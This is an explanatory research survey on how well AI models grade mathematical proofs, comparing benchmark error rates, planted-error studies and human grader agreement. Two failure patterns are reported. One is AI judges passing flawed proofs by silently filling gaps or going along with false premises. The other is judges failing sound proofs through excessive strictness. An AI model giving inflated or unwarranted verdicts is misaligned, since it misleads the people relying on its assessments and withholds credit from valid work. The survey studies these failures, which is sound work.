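Error rates from different benchmarks can hardly be compared, even for two versions of the same model. GPT-5.2 Pro wrongly rejected 8.8% of the good proofs in QEDBench, while GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected 33.1% of those in VerifierBench. Their false acceptance rates were similar, at 38.0% and 35.0%. QEDBench gave its judges a rubric, tolerated small oversights and didn't select for difficulty, so the difference between GPT-5.2 Pro's 38.0% false acceptance rate there and GPT-5.5's 26.7% on VerifierBench doesn't measure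 progress.

### Do better proof writers make better graders?

Kong and colleagues compared how well models write and grade proofs, using 31 qualifying-exam problems. Eleven entries, including GPT-5.5 at two effort levels, wrote proofs for these problems and graded 91 proofs by other models. Most of the published percentages are consistent with 46 of those 91 proofs being valid and 45 flawed. An automatic grader that Kong and colleagues had trained scored the proofs the entries wrote.

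Spearman's correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Models' skill at writing proofs had a correlation of 0.784 with credit for rejecting flawed proofs, but only 0.214 with balanced F1. GPT-5.5-xhigh wrote the best proofs and earned the most credit for rejecting flawed ones, but it accepted only 53% of the valid proofs, which lowered its balanced F1. GLM-5.2 had the best balanced F1, although it was only a middling proof writer.

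The second correlation is very uncertain. With so few entries, a rough 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.7. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlation is 0.61 without the two GPT-5.5 entries, and −0.44 if the two weakest writers are left out instead. The correlation with rejecting flawed proofs stays at about 0.6 in both cases. The evidence that good proof writers catch more errors is therefore fairly solid, but the evidence that they are no better at grading overall is weak.

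Naik and colleagues found a similar pattern on olympiad proofs. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the small open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Small models accepted flawed proofs an average of 13.3 percentage points more often than frontier models, but the two groups' rates of rejecting good proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Frontier models were also more consistent when they graded the same proof again.

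The prompt can matter more than the choice of model. One prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by up to 27.3 points, more than twice the gap between the best and worst models. Strong judges also have less of an advantage when graders are given a reference solution. When Grayzel supplied one, cheap models matched frontier models on pass-or-fail grading.

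These comparisons can't show whether learning to solve problems makes a model better at grading. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 19,200 problems with checkable final answers. The model's accuracy on new problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its balanced accuracy in grading the olympiad proofs in IMO-GradingBench, which experts had also graded, went from 53.8% to 52.4%. Training a larger model to write proofs might have a different effect.

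### Planted errors in olympiad proofs

The October 2026 study by Ospanov and colleagues covers 20 models and uses the usual grading scale of 0 to 7. The researchers planted errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems rather than collecting solvers' own mistakes. Each error, such as a logical gap or a misapplied theorem, was meant to lower the score by a particular number of points. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions.

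The experts' grades agreed with each other at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. Every model's agreement with the experts was below 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education, even when the model had the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53.

Newer or larger models weren't reliably better at grading. With the full material and a single attempt, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.57 and the later Gemini 3 Pro 0.47, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.63 and the larger V4-Pro 0.59. These differences could easily be due to chance, because the test used 48 solutions to only six problems. Reasoning before answering had a much larger effect. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 0.23.

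The same judge can be lenient or harsh depending on whether it has the marking scheme. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave over a point too many on average with the scheme and about half a point too few without it.

Since planting errors by hand is slow, Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant them. Given a correct solution, the marking scheme and a target score for each criterion, the model wrote a flawed version, checked whether the errors matched the target and revised until they did. This produced 200 proofs from four competitions. When experts graded a sample of 50, their grades agreed with the targets at a kappa of 0.78. On USAMO 2025 problems, the judges' kappa was 0.07 higher on these proofs than on the hand-made ones, so the synthetic errors were somewhat easier to grade.

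Ospanov and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on the synthetic proofs and tested them on USAMO 2025. With the full material, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 0.02 to 0.35 and Qwen3.5-27B from 0.36 to 0.47. The training data included proofs for the same six problems, and when trained without them, the 9B model reached only 0.23. Its blind score barely changed in either case, so it seems to have learned to apply a marking scheme more than to find errors unaided.

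In another grading method, MABGrader, the model first writes the strongest argument it can for each grade from 0 to 7, then scores how well each argument holds up. An algorithm chooses which arguments to re-examine, and ties go to the lower grade. This method raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63. Taking the majority of 16 ordinary attempts had made almost no difference, because the attempts mostly repeated the same mistake. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MABGrader did no better than majority voting with the model's best prompt. The method also needs a marking scheme and a reference solution, which limits its use outside competitions.

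These scores depend as much on the type of flaw as on the judge. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-27B had a kappa of 0.36 on the planted errors but 0.80 on ProofBench, the expert-graded set of model-written proofs from Ma and colleagues. The model received the full material in both tests. Part of the difference may come from the spread of grades, since kappa tends to be higher when a set contains many clearly good and clearly bad proofs. Even so, a judge that scores well on one set of proofs may not score well on another.

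### What is known about the newest judges

No published study appears to report error rates for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 in grading written proofs. The most recent judges with measured results are the four that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested in October 2026. The table shows their balanced accuracy, in percent, on IMO-GradingBench and on Hard2Verify, which has 200 proofs that are hard to check.

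| Judge | IMO-GradingBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.2 | 85.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.8 | 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.7 | 83.1 |

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues don't report the rates of false acceptance and false rejection separately, but balanced accuracy determines their sum. For Claude Fable 5.1 on IMO-GradingBench, the two rates add up to about 29 percentage points. The model might wrongly accept 15% of flawed proofs and wrongly reject 14% of good ones, or nearly all its errors might be of one type.

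These scores are well above the 67% balanced accuracy that Claude Opus 4.8's VerifierBench results imply, but much of the difference could come from the proofs being graded. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of about 72% on VerifierBench but 87.7% in Naik and colleagues' olympiad tests. That 87.7% is higher than the score of any of the four newer models on IMO-GradingBench, one of the three sets Naik and colleagues used. The prompts differed too, so this doesn't show that grading has stopped improving. Measuring progress at university level would require running the new models on VerifierBench or QEDBench.

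Evidence from research proofs is limited. *SnapJudge* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to rate the severity of errors in proofs from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Reviewers had pointed out a flaw in 17 of the proofs and described 13 others as correct. For a random pair with one proof from each group, the model rated the flawed proof as worse with probability 0.81, where guessing would give 0.5. The sample is small, and reviewers can miss errors.

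People who use recent models as graders often add safeguards. For USAMO 2026, the MathArena benchmark team used a jury of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. When the three scores were within a point of each other, the team took the lowest, because AI judges tend to be too generous (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). The team then reviewed every solution by hand.

*Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026) reports using GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to verify proofs and fix inaccuracies, but one paper isn't enough to estimate their error rate. GPT-6 Astra also ranks first on an unrelated benchmark, *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write programs that check the work of AI agents. That ranking is a poor guide to how well GPT-6 Astra would grade mathematics, because every model on the benchmark was worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid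 ones, the reverse of what most judges did on Kong and colleagues' proofs.

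## Why do AI judges pass flawed proofs and fail sound ones?

Error rates show how often a judge is wrong, but not why. Researchers have looked for the causes in two ways. Some read the judges' written assessments and describe the mistakes in them. Others change one thing, such as the prompt, and have the judge grade the same proofs again. These experiments are better evidence, because a model's written assessment may not match how it reached its verdict. Several popular explanations still rest on a handful of examples.

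### Repeated mistakes and silent repairs

Naik and colleagues examined olympiad proofs that judges had wrongly accepted, and published two of the assessments, both by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. One proof combined inequalities in an invalid way. A simple example of such an error is subtracting c < d from a < b to get a − c < b − d, which fails for 1 < 2 and 0 < 5. The judge restated the invalid step and endorsed it.

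In the other proof, the solver left a case analysis incomplete. The judge made up the missing justification and passed the proof without reporting the gap. Expert readers fill gaps too, but this judge gave the solver credit for an argument the judge had supplied.

Naik and colleagues describe both patterns as common across the models they tested, but give no counts. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic puzzles, has a similar example of silent repair. One solver derived a conclusion from two facts without citing the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the AI judges accepted it. The puzzle included the rule, and another model cited it in a correct solution, so a human grader might also have forgiven the omission. Still, the example shows that AI judges fill gaps without being told to, and the checker confirms that this gap exists.

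Naik and colleagues then tested whether GPT-OSS-120B could find the errors it had missed if it was prompted differently. They took 140 flawed olympiad proofs and had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each, using a correct proof and grading guidelines. A coding agent then wrote and revised prompts for the judge until, for nearly every proof, at least one prompt led it to the described error. Across the final 12 prompts, the judge found 137 of the 140 errors. With the best single prompt reported, which told it to assume that a proof is wrong until convinced otherwise, it found 108.

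One of the 12 prompts directly uses silent repair by having the judge try to fix the proof and reject it if any fix is needed. This prompt led the same model to report the gap in the example with the incomplete case analysis.

The experiment gives the judge 12 chances per proof, and the agent tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs. A model also decided whether each reported error matched the description, and the researchers checked only 15 of the descriptions. Even so, a judge that rejected every proof would not have named the right errors. On olympiad proofs, GPT-OSS-120B therefore seems to miss many errors because an ordinary grading prompt doesn't make it look for them. Lack of ability may matter more for other models. With the same prompts, Qwen3.5-35B found errors in only 90 of the proofs, and about 85% of those matched the descriptions.

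### Do judges check steps but miss the whole argument?

A proof can fail even though each step looks fine on its own. One graph theory problem in QEDBench is about the dual of a plane graph (a graph drawn without crossing edges). The dual has one vertex in each region of the drawing and one edge crossing each original edge. The dual's regions correspond to the original graph's vertices only if the original graph is connected. For example, two separate points with no edges leave a single region, so the dual is a single point, which has one region even though the original graph has two vertices.

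None of the five solvers used the assumption that the graph is connected, and the expert gave each proof 0.5. Gonzalez and colleagues report that a Claude model gave one of these proofs 0.9 and called the construction "mathematically sound". To catch this error, a judge has to check for assumptions the argument needed but never used, as with the missing word "uniformly" in the proof about integrals.

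Kong and colleagues think this is a general weakness. They took the flawed proofs that two judges had accepted in VerifierBench and sorted them by type of error. They also sorted the errors those two models made when writing their own proofs.

| Type of error | Missed by GPT-5.5-xhigh | Missed by Intern-S2-Preview | In GPT-5.5-xhigh's own proofs | In Intern-S2-Preview's own proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
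| Reasoning | 74 | 152 | 26 | 81 |
| Structure | 25 | 59 | 2 | 18 |
| Strategy | 11 | 34 | 41 | 48 |
| Assumptions | 1 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 112 | 251 | 94 | 177 |

Reasoning and structural errors account for 88% of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh missed and 84% of those that Intern-S2-Preview missed. Reasoning errors include unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims and miscalculations. Structural errors are incomplete arguments and wrong references to earlier steps. Most of the other missed proofs have strategy errors, such as proving the wrong statement, or assumption errors, such as misapplying a theorem.

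Kong and colleagues conclude that judges struggle with errors that require checking the whole argument, but the error categories only partly support this. Reasoning errors include miscalculations and false claims, which a judge could find by checking one line. Structural errors fit the explanation better, but they make up less than a quarter of the errors judges missed.

The counts also depend on how common each type of error is among the flawed proofs in VerifierBench. If nearly all of those proofs had reasoning or structural errors, the counts wouldn't show that judges are more likely to miss these errors than others. Only 30% of GPT-5.5-xhigh's own failed proofs and 56% of Intern-S2-Preview's had errors of these two types. If VerifierBench has a similar mix, judges miss reasoning and structural errors much more often than they miss a wrong strategy or assumption. However, the VerifierBench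 proofs came from a range of models and were selected for difficulty, so their mix could be quite different.

An experiment on research proofs suggests that AI judges catch more flawed proofs when they check each step closely. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, used 21 proofs of problems from the First Proof challenge, 10 of them invalid. A judge that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10. The two it missed contained false mathematics that was unfamiliar to the model and looked rigorous. Sun then had the judge write out every step in more detail and record what it took from the proof, what it took from outside sources and what was trivial. The judge rejected all 10 invalid proofs when it also had to support each outside result with a proof or a precise citation.

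With so few proofs, the improvement from 8 to 10 could be chance. The new procedure also rejects any proof that the judge can't finish verifying, which alone would increase rejections. Still, the result suggests that judges fail at checking individual steps, not only at putting them together. Writing out the steps made the judge check claims that it had otherwise accepted because they sounded right.

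### Finding a flaw and giving credit anyway

In some runs, Gonzalez and colleagues let the judges write an analysis before or after their decision. The judges often described a substantial flaw and still gave the proof a passing or overly generous score. When the researchers replaced the six-step scale with pass or fail, the most lenient judges still passed many proofs that experts had failed. The researchers conclude that the problem lies partly in how judges turn their criticism into a score.

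One analysis problem asks for a function that belongs to the space L^p, meaning that the p-th power of its absolute value has a finite integral, but to no L^q with q ≠ p. GPT-5.2 Pro detected that a solver's function also belongs to L^q for every q below p and that the attempted fix couldn't work, but still gave the proof 0.5 for achieving part of the goal. In another case, a solver answered a question about minimum spanning trees with a proof that an unrelated problem is computationally hard. The experts gave it 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro gave it 0.25 for being coherent.

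Neither score is a pass, so these examples explain inflated averages better than false acceptances. Gonzalez and colleagues don't report how often a judge described a fatal flaw and then passed the proof. That number would be useful because a second reader can use the judge's report to correct a bad score only if the judge found the flaw.

### Presentation and loyalty to a model family

Dense notation can make a weak proof look rigorous. Gonzalez and colleagues measured the share of each proof written in LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas, and compared it with the judges' scores. The correlation was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick. For GPT-5.2 Pro it was −0.036, which is not statistically significant.

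With a correlation of 0.16, density accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores. The correlation could also arise without bias if better proofs happened to contain more formulas, but then GPT-5.2 Pro, whose scores tracked the experts' more closely, should have shown a positive correlation too. This suggests that the other two judges have a small bias, though one far too small to explain why Llama 4 Maverick accepted three quarters of the flawed proofs. A cleaner test would be to rewrite the same proof with more or fewer symbols and have the judge grade both versions.

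Another possible cause is that judges favour proofs by models from their own company. Gonzalez and colleagues tested this with a regression that predicts a judge's score from the expert's score, the judge's general strictness and whether the judge and solver belong to the same model family, while allowing for differences between individual proofs. On a 0-to-1 scale, the family effect was +0.033 for Gemini, −0.002 for Claude, −0.009 for GPT and −0.014 for DeepSeek.

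Only Gemini's family-preference effect is positive, at 0.033, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a fifth of the proofs, so the effect adds less than 0.01 to the Gemini judge's average score, which was 0.06 above the experts'. Family preference therefore explains little of the general leniency, though it could matter in a close comparison between a Gemini solver and a rival.

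### Proofs of false statements

Language models tend to go along with what users tell them, a habit called sycophancy. *BrokenMath* (2025) altered competition theorems to make them false and asked models to prove them. The models often produced convincing but flawed proofs, more often when they also struggled with the original problem. The countermeasures it tested reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it.

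Newer solvers can do much better. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes BrokenArXiv, which prompts models to prove claims that recent research papers have refuted. On the August 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, sometimes did. Both tests measure how models behave as solvers, so they don't show whether the same models would reject someone else's proof of a false statement.

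The evidence on judges comes mainly from two flawed problems in QEDBench. In the abstract algebra problem where nearly every judge gave 0.9 to proofs of a false statement, one solver claimed that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain. This would mean that every ideal consists of the multiples of a single polynomial, which is false for the ideal of all polynomials with no constant term. A judge could have caught this textbook error even while assuming the problem's statement was true, so accepting such a proof may be an ordinary failure to check its steps rather than a result of the false premise.

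The other problem asks for a proof that a graph has a unique minimum spanning tree if and only if it has two stated properties. One direction is false, and some solvers gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 gave one such solution 0.75, a fail, because the solver had refuted the statement instead of proving it. Gonzalez and colleagues present this as a case where the judge penalized a solution for being correct.

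However, DeepSeek-V3 also praised the solver for showing that the second property alone is equivalent to uniqueness. An expert gave GPT-5 Pro's solution only 0.25 and called this same claim false. If DeepSeek-V3 was grading the same solution, its score was too high, and it deducted points for the wrong thing. We can't clearly distinguish sycophancy from a failure to check in either problem.

### Why judges reject sound proofs

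GPT-5.5-xhigh wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs in VerifierBench. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, meaning that the judge treated a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. Intern-S2-Preview wrongly rejected only 17, of which 12 were due to excessive strictness and 5 to a different reading of the problem or proof.

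Sun's study shows one way "excessive strictness" can arise. The step-by-step judge failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs because they relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. One of these proofs was about a subgroup of a real semisimple Lie group, a type of continuous symmetry group. Specialists assume such groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them. The general definition doesn't guarantee this, so the judge didn't assume it and couldn't complete the proof.

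From the text alone, this omission looks much like the missing assumption in the plane dual problem, because both arguments need a property that the writer never mentions. Experts accept one omission because everyone in the field makes the assumption, and penalise the other because the assumption is part of what the problem tests. A judge without that background can only treat all gaps alike, so it will pass flawed proofs if it fills gaps freely and reject sound ones if it refuses to fill them.

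Prompts can shift a judge from passing flawed proofs to failing sound ones. With the strict step-by-step prompt that lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, most models that Naik and colleagues tested accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many more sound ones. The proofs and the models stayed the same, so the prompt must have caused the change. They suggest that a judge working step by step may object to something that a later part of the proof resolves. They didn't test that explanation separately, and the prompt's strict tone alone may have caused the extra rejections.

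### Why the direction changes with the subject and the author

Expert conventions differ between subjects, so a single grading policy can be too harsh in one subject and too lenient in another. Judges tended to be harsh in complex analysis, where a proof may skip routine steps of a contour integral, and generous in combinatorics, where the skipped step is often the main thing to be proved. On the problem about alternating permutations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did some correct calculations and then asserted a version of the claim without proving it, and the expert gave it 0.25. A judge that treats such an assertion as a routine omission will give far too much credit. This explanation fits the pattern, but no experiment has isolated it.

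Who wrote the proof also matters. Most AI judges are too lenient on proofs written by models, but in teaching studies from 2026 they were often harsher than people. In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and an AI system each graded 30 student answers to a five-part proof question from an undergraduate computer science course. The AI system had the rubric and the instructor's solution, and it used three copies of OpenAI's o3-mini, two to grade and one to choose between their results.

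The human assistants chose the same rubric category for solution quality 86.7% of the time. The AI system agreed with the graduate assistants 67.3% of the time and with the undergraduate assistants 62.7% of the time. On the first part of the question, the AI system agreed with the graduate assistants on every answer. On the last part, which depended on earlier ones, it agreed with them on only a third of the answers, while the human assistants agreed with each other on 93%.

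When the human assistants disagreed, one of them had often overlooked an error. The AI system often found real errors but put them in a more serious category. It also penalised students for skipping steps that the course didn't require, and sometimes for using a different method from the instructor's. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that people make allowances when an early mistake affects later parts, which would explain the drop on the last part. The study covers one question and an old, small model, and it doesn't count how often each kind of disagreement occurred.

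Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, found similar harshness in newer models. They had six model configurations, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.5, grade a discrete mathematics exam taken by 28 students. Under the first prompt, which required explicit evidence and complete justification, the models often withheld credit for partly correct ideas. A second prompt that allowed credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation reduced the average error per question for all six configurations, for example from 2.29 to 1.87 points for ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking.

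The more generous prompt mostly changed the level of the scores and did little to help the models distinguish strong students from weak ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in total exam scores fell from 12.7 to 8.0 points, but the correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. For the two Claude models and ChatGPT 5.5, the correlation barely changed. Much of the harshness evidently came from the first prompt. The sample is small, and Sapkota and Murshed had no second set of human grades to check the first.

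A preference for arguments that look explicit and complete could explain why AI judges pass flawed proofs and fail sound ones. Students skip steps, use untidy notation and make mistakes that are easy to see, so a judge with this preference would mark their proofs down. Models write fluent proofs that appear to justify every step, and stronger models make errors that are harder to see, so the same judge would pass their proofs.

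This is only an inference, because the studies differ in much more than who wrote the proofs. The teaching studies measured partial credit on undergraduate work, while QEDBench and VerifierBench mainly measured whether a judge passed harder proofs. Their prompts and models differed too. To isolate the effect of who wrote the proof, researchers could have one judge grade student and model proofs of the same problems under the same prompt. They could then rewrite the students' proofs in a model's style, keeping the errors, and see whether the grades rise.

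## How far do human experts agree with one another?

Two competent people can give the same proof different grades, so an AI judge may differ from an expert without being wrong. In QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues assigned each problem to two experts where possible and had a third settle disagreements, but the results use only the final grades. Other researchers have measured agreement between human graders directly, and their figures vary widely.

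### How often do two graders agree?

For *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), research mathematicians wrote problems in their own fields and graded models' solutions from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete solution). To test the grading, several people independently graded solutions to 18 of the problems, producing 144 pairs of grades. The two grades were identical in 56.2% of the pairs and at most one point apart in 89.6%. Cohen's kappa was 0.40, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 27% exact agreement.

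The graders also answered yes-or-no questions about each solution. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 70.4% on whether the solution contained a calculation error and 66.7% on whether its logic was incorrect. Two graders answering by coin flip would agree half the time. Experts may therefore agree that an answer is right but disagree about the proof.

Some of the disagreements were mistakes. The second grader sometimes marked a solution wrong because they didn't know that a theorem cited by the model existed. Schmitt and colleagues expect this to happen less in the benchmark's normal grading, because the author of a problem usually knows the literature around it.

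Markers don't necessarily agree more on easier mathematics. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026) used 65 answers to exercises from a first-year course at Imperial College London. Three students who had already taken the course wrote the answers, some with deliberate mistakes. One marker graded every answer from 0 to 5, and two others graded half each. The two grades matched for only 32.3% of the answers and differed by 1.08 points on average.

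Agreement was much higher on the olympiad proofs with planted errors that Ospanov and colleagues used.

| Study | Level | Scale | Same grade | Within one point | Other measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmitt and colleagues | Research | 0–3 | 56.2% | 89.6% | Kappa 0.40 |
| Gohr and colleagues | First-year university | 0–5 | 32.3% | 72.3% | Pearson 0.49 |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Olympiad | 0–7 | 58% | 85% | Pearson 0.89 |

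The olympiad result is stronger than it looks because its scale is wider. Two people choosing scores at random would land within one point of each other 34% of the time on a scale of 0 to 7, compared with 62.5% on a scale of 0 to 3. The olympiad marking scheme gives points for specific steps, and each planted error targeted particular points, so the graders had less to decide for themselves.

Nader and colleagues report kappas of 0.57 and 0.52 for one pair of experts grading graduate-level proofs in graph theory, depending on which prompt the solvers had received. GPT-5.2 Pro's kappa with QEDBench's experts was 0.56. Because kappa depends on the mix of proofs, these similar values don't show that the model is as good as a second expert, but a kappa of 0.56 is less alarming than it would be if experts nearly always agreed.

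### How well could a perfect judge score?

Inconsistent expert grades limit the correlation that any judge can reach. Let T be the grade a proof deserves and X = T + E the grade an expert gives, where the error E averages zero and is unrelated to T. The reliability of the expert's grades, ρ, is the share of their variance that comes from T:

ρ = Var(T)/Var(X).

Nobody can observe T, but the correlation between two experts' grades equals Var(T)/Var(X), which is ρ, if their errors are independent and of the same size. This is because their grades then have only T in common.

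A perfect judge would return T itself. The covariance of T and X is Var(T), so the judge's correlation with the expert is

Var(T)/√(Var(T) × Var(X)) = √ρ.

If a judge makes errors that are independent of the expert's, its correlation with the expert equals its correlation with T, the grade a proof deserves, multiplied by √ρ. Dividing the judge's correlation with the expert by √ρ therefore estimates how well the judge tracks T.

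GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the QEDBench experts was 0.69. The table shows what that correlation would mean at several assumed values of ρ, the reliability of a single expert's grades. The lowest and highest values are the correlations from the undergraduate and olympiad studies. The last two columns assume that the reference grade is the average of two experts' grades, which has a reliability of 2ρ/(1 + ρ).

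| Reliability of one expert (ρ) | Ceiling, one expert | Judge's correlation with T | Ceiling, average of two | Judge's correlation with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

If QEDBench had used one expert per proof and its experts agreed no better than the undergraduate markers, the judge's 0.69 would be almost the best possible score. With olympiad-level agreement, the judge could still improve a lot. The columns for two experts are closer to what Gonzalez and colleagues did, and in those columns the judge scores below the best possible score at every reliability shown.

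The same reasoning helps interpret the AI results Gohr and colleagues report. Their system writes feedback on a student's proof, and a second model then infers a grade from that feedback. Grades from the best version, built on GPT-4.1, correlated with the human grades at between 0.57 and 0.64, depending on which model inferred the grade. The two humans' grades correlated with each other at only 0.49.

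This comparison favours the AI system because its grades were compared with a cleaner set of human grades, which one of the researchers had produced by reviewing the graders' disagreements and reconciling their grades. A third human as reliable as the first two would be expected to have a correlation of 0.57 with the average of their grades and 0.70 with error-free grades. The AI system's correlations fall between these figures, so it was probably about as good as another human grader or slightly worse.

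The sample is also small, at 65 answers, so a rough 95% interval for the correlation between the humans' grades runs from 0.28 to 0.66. Gohr and colleagues used about half of the answers to develop their prompts, and the reported system was the best of 40 combinations of model and workflow. On the other hand, having to infer a grade from written feedback probably held the AI system back.

Correlation doesn't measure leniency, so we need a separate calculation for pass-or-fail verdicts. The earlier calculation for QEDBench assumed a 10% expert error rate, but we can estimate it from how often experts agree. If each expert independently gives the wrong verdict with probability e, two experts agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90.4% for pass-or-fail grading in mathematics competitions, which implies an error rate of about 5%. At that rate and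 QEDBench's pass rate, a perfect judge would appear to accept about 11% of flawed proofs.

About 16% of the final expert verdicts would have to be wrong for a perfect judge to appear as lenient as GPT-5.2 Pro, with its 38% rate. Since a third expert settled disagreements, each expert would have to be wrong about 25% of the time, and the first two would agree on only 62% of proofs. Explaining Llama 4 Maverick's 74.8% in the same way would require each expert to be wrong on about a third of the proofs, and two experts would then agree only 55% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

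These calculations treat disagreement as random error, which it isn't when experts consistently apply different standards. Averaging those experts' grades doesn't produce a correct grade.

### One omission on both sides of the pass threshold

An algorithms problem in QEDBench shows how a difference in standards can change a verdict. In a graph with n vertices, every set of exactly n/2 vertices has at least n/2 + αn neighbours, where α is a positive constant. There are also sets of vertices W₁, W₂, …, Wₖ, each with at least (1 − α)n members. The task is to prove that some path, which may repeat vertices, has its first vertex in W₁, its second in W₂, and so on.

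A natural way to prove this is to track every vertex that such a path can reach. Let U₁ be W₁, and let Uᵢ₊₁ be the set of vertices in Wᵢ₊₁ that have a neighbour in Uᵢ. If no Uᵢ is empty, we can start from any vertex in Uₖ and trace a path back to W₁. The proof shows by induction that each Uᵢ has at least n/2 vertices.

U₁ is large enough because no set can have more than n neighbours, so α is at most 1/2 and (1 − α)n is at least n/2. Now suppose Uᵢ has at least n/2 vertices. By the assumption about the graph, it has at least n/2 + αn neighbours. At most αn vertices lie outside Wᵢ₊₁, so at least n/2 of these neighbours lie inside it, and they make up Uᵢ₊₁.

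This proof has a gap because the assumption covers only sets of exactly n/2 vertices, and Uᵢ may be larger. The fix is to take a subset S of Uᵢ with exactly n/2 vertices. S has at least n/2 + αn neighbours, and every neighbour of S is also a neighbour of Uᵢ (monotonicity), so Uᵢ has at least n/2 + αn neighbours too.

The expert rubric gives 0.75, a fail, if the writer seems to believe that the assumption applies directly to larger sets. If the writer states monotonicity elsewhere or clearly intends to use it here, the score is 0.9, a pass. The rubric also lists using sets of the wrong size among the reasons for a 0.5. When the writer's reasoning isn't clear from the proof, graders have to guess it. If an expert then gives 0.75 and an AI judge gives 0.9, the judge's verdict counts as a false acceptance, although both may have read the proof correctly.

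Another mistake on the same problem isn't open to this dispute, because it makes the argument invalid under any standard. A solver might pick any vertex in W₁, then a neighbour of it in W₂, and continue one vertex at a time. This can fail in a graph with ten vertices, where nine are all joined to one another and the tenth is isolated. Any five vertices have nine neighbours between them, so the assumption holds with α = 0.4. But W₁ may contain the isolated vertex, and a solver who starts there has no neighbour to move to. The rubric gives this argument 0.5.

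### Do mathematicians share one standard?

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it didn't change their minds when shown a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it.

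If the mathematicians had just missed the problem, many should have changed their verdict once they saw it. Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity, but one argument can't show how often this matters. A survey of 94 mathematicians found strong agreement that typical proofs by standard methods were valid, and disagreement about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. This consensus may not extend to the proofs in QEDBench, which mostly use standard methods but in many cases have flaws.

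Mathematicians seem to agree more about proof in general than about particular proofs. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) found that mathematicians broadly agree on how to explain what they mean by proof. But in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked mathematicians to assess one proof and found wide disagreement about qualities including its precision.

In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, Moore had four mathematicians score six student proofs out of 10. According to Gohr and colleagues' summary of the results, disagreement about how serious the mistakes were caused more of the variation in scores than errors in reading the proofs did.

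In the interviews for *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians also judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they thought a student or a fellow mathematician had written them. Experts who know that a model wrote a proof may likewise fill in more or fewer gaps than they would for a colleague.

Written instructions can set the standard in advance, but different instructions lead to different verdicts. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) includes two grading policies. The policy for olympiad solutions treats a missing nontrivial argument as a substantial error, even if the strategy is clear. The other accepts expert-level sketches, so the same gap is minor if the solution states the claim it needs and gives a coherent way to prove it. Under both policies, a proof fails if its core argument requires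 a false claim.

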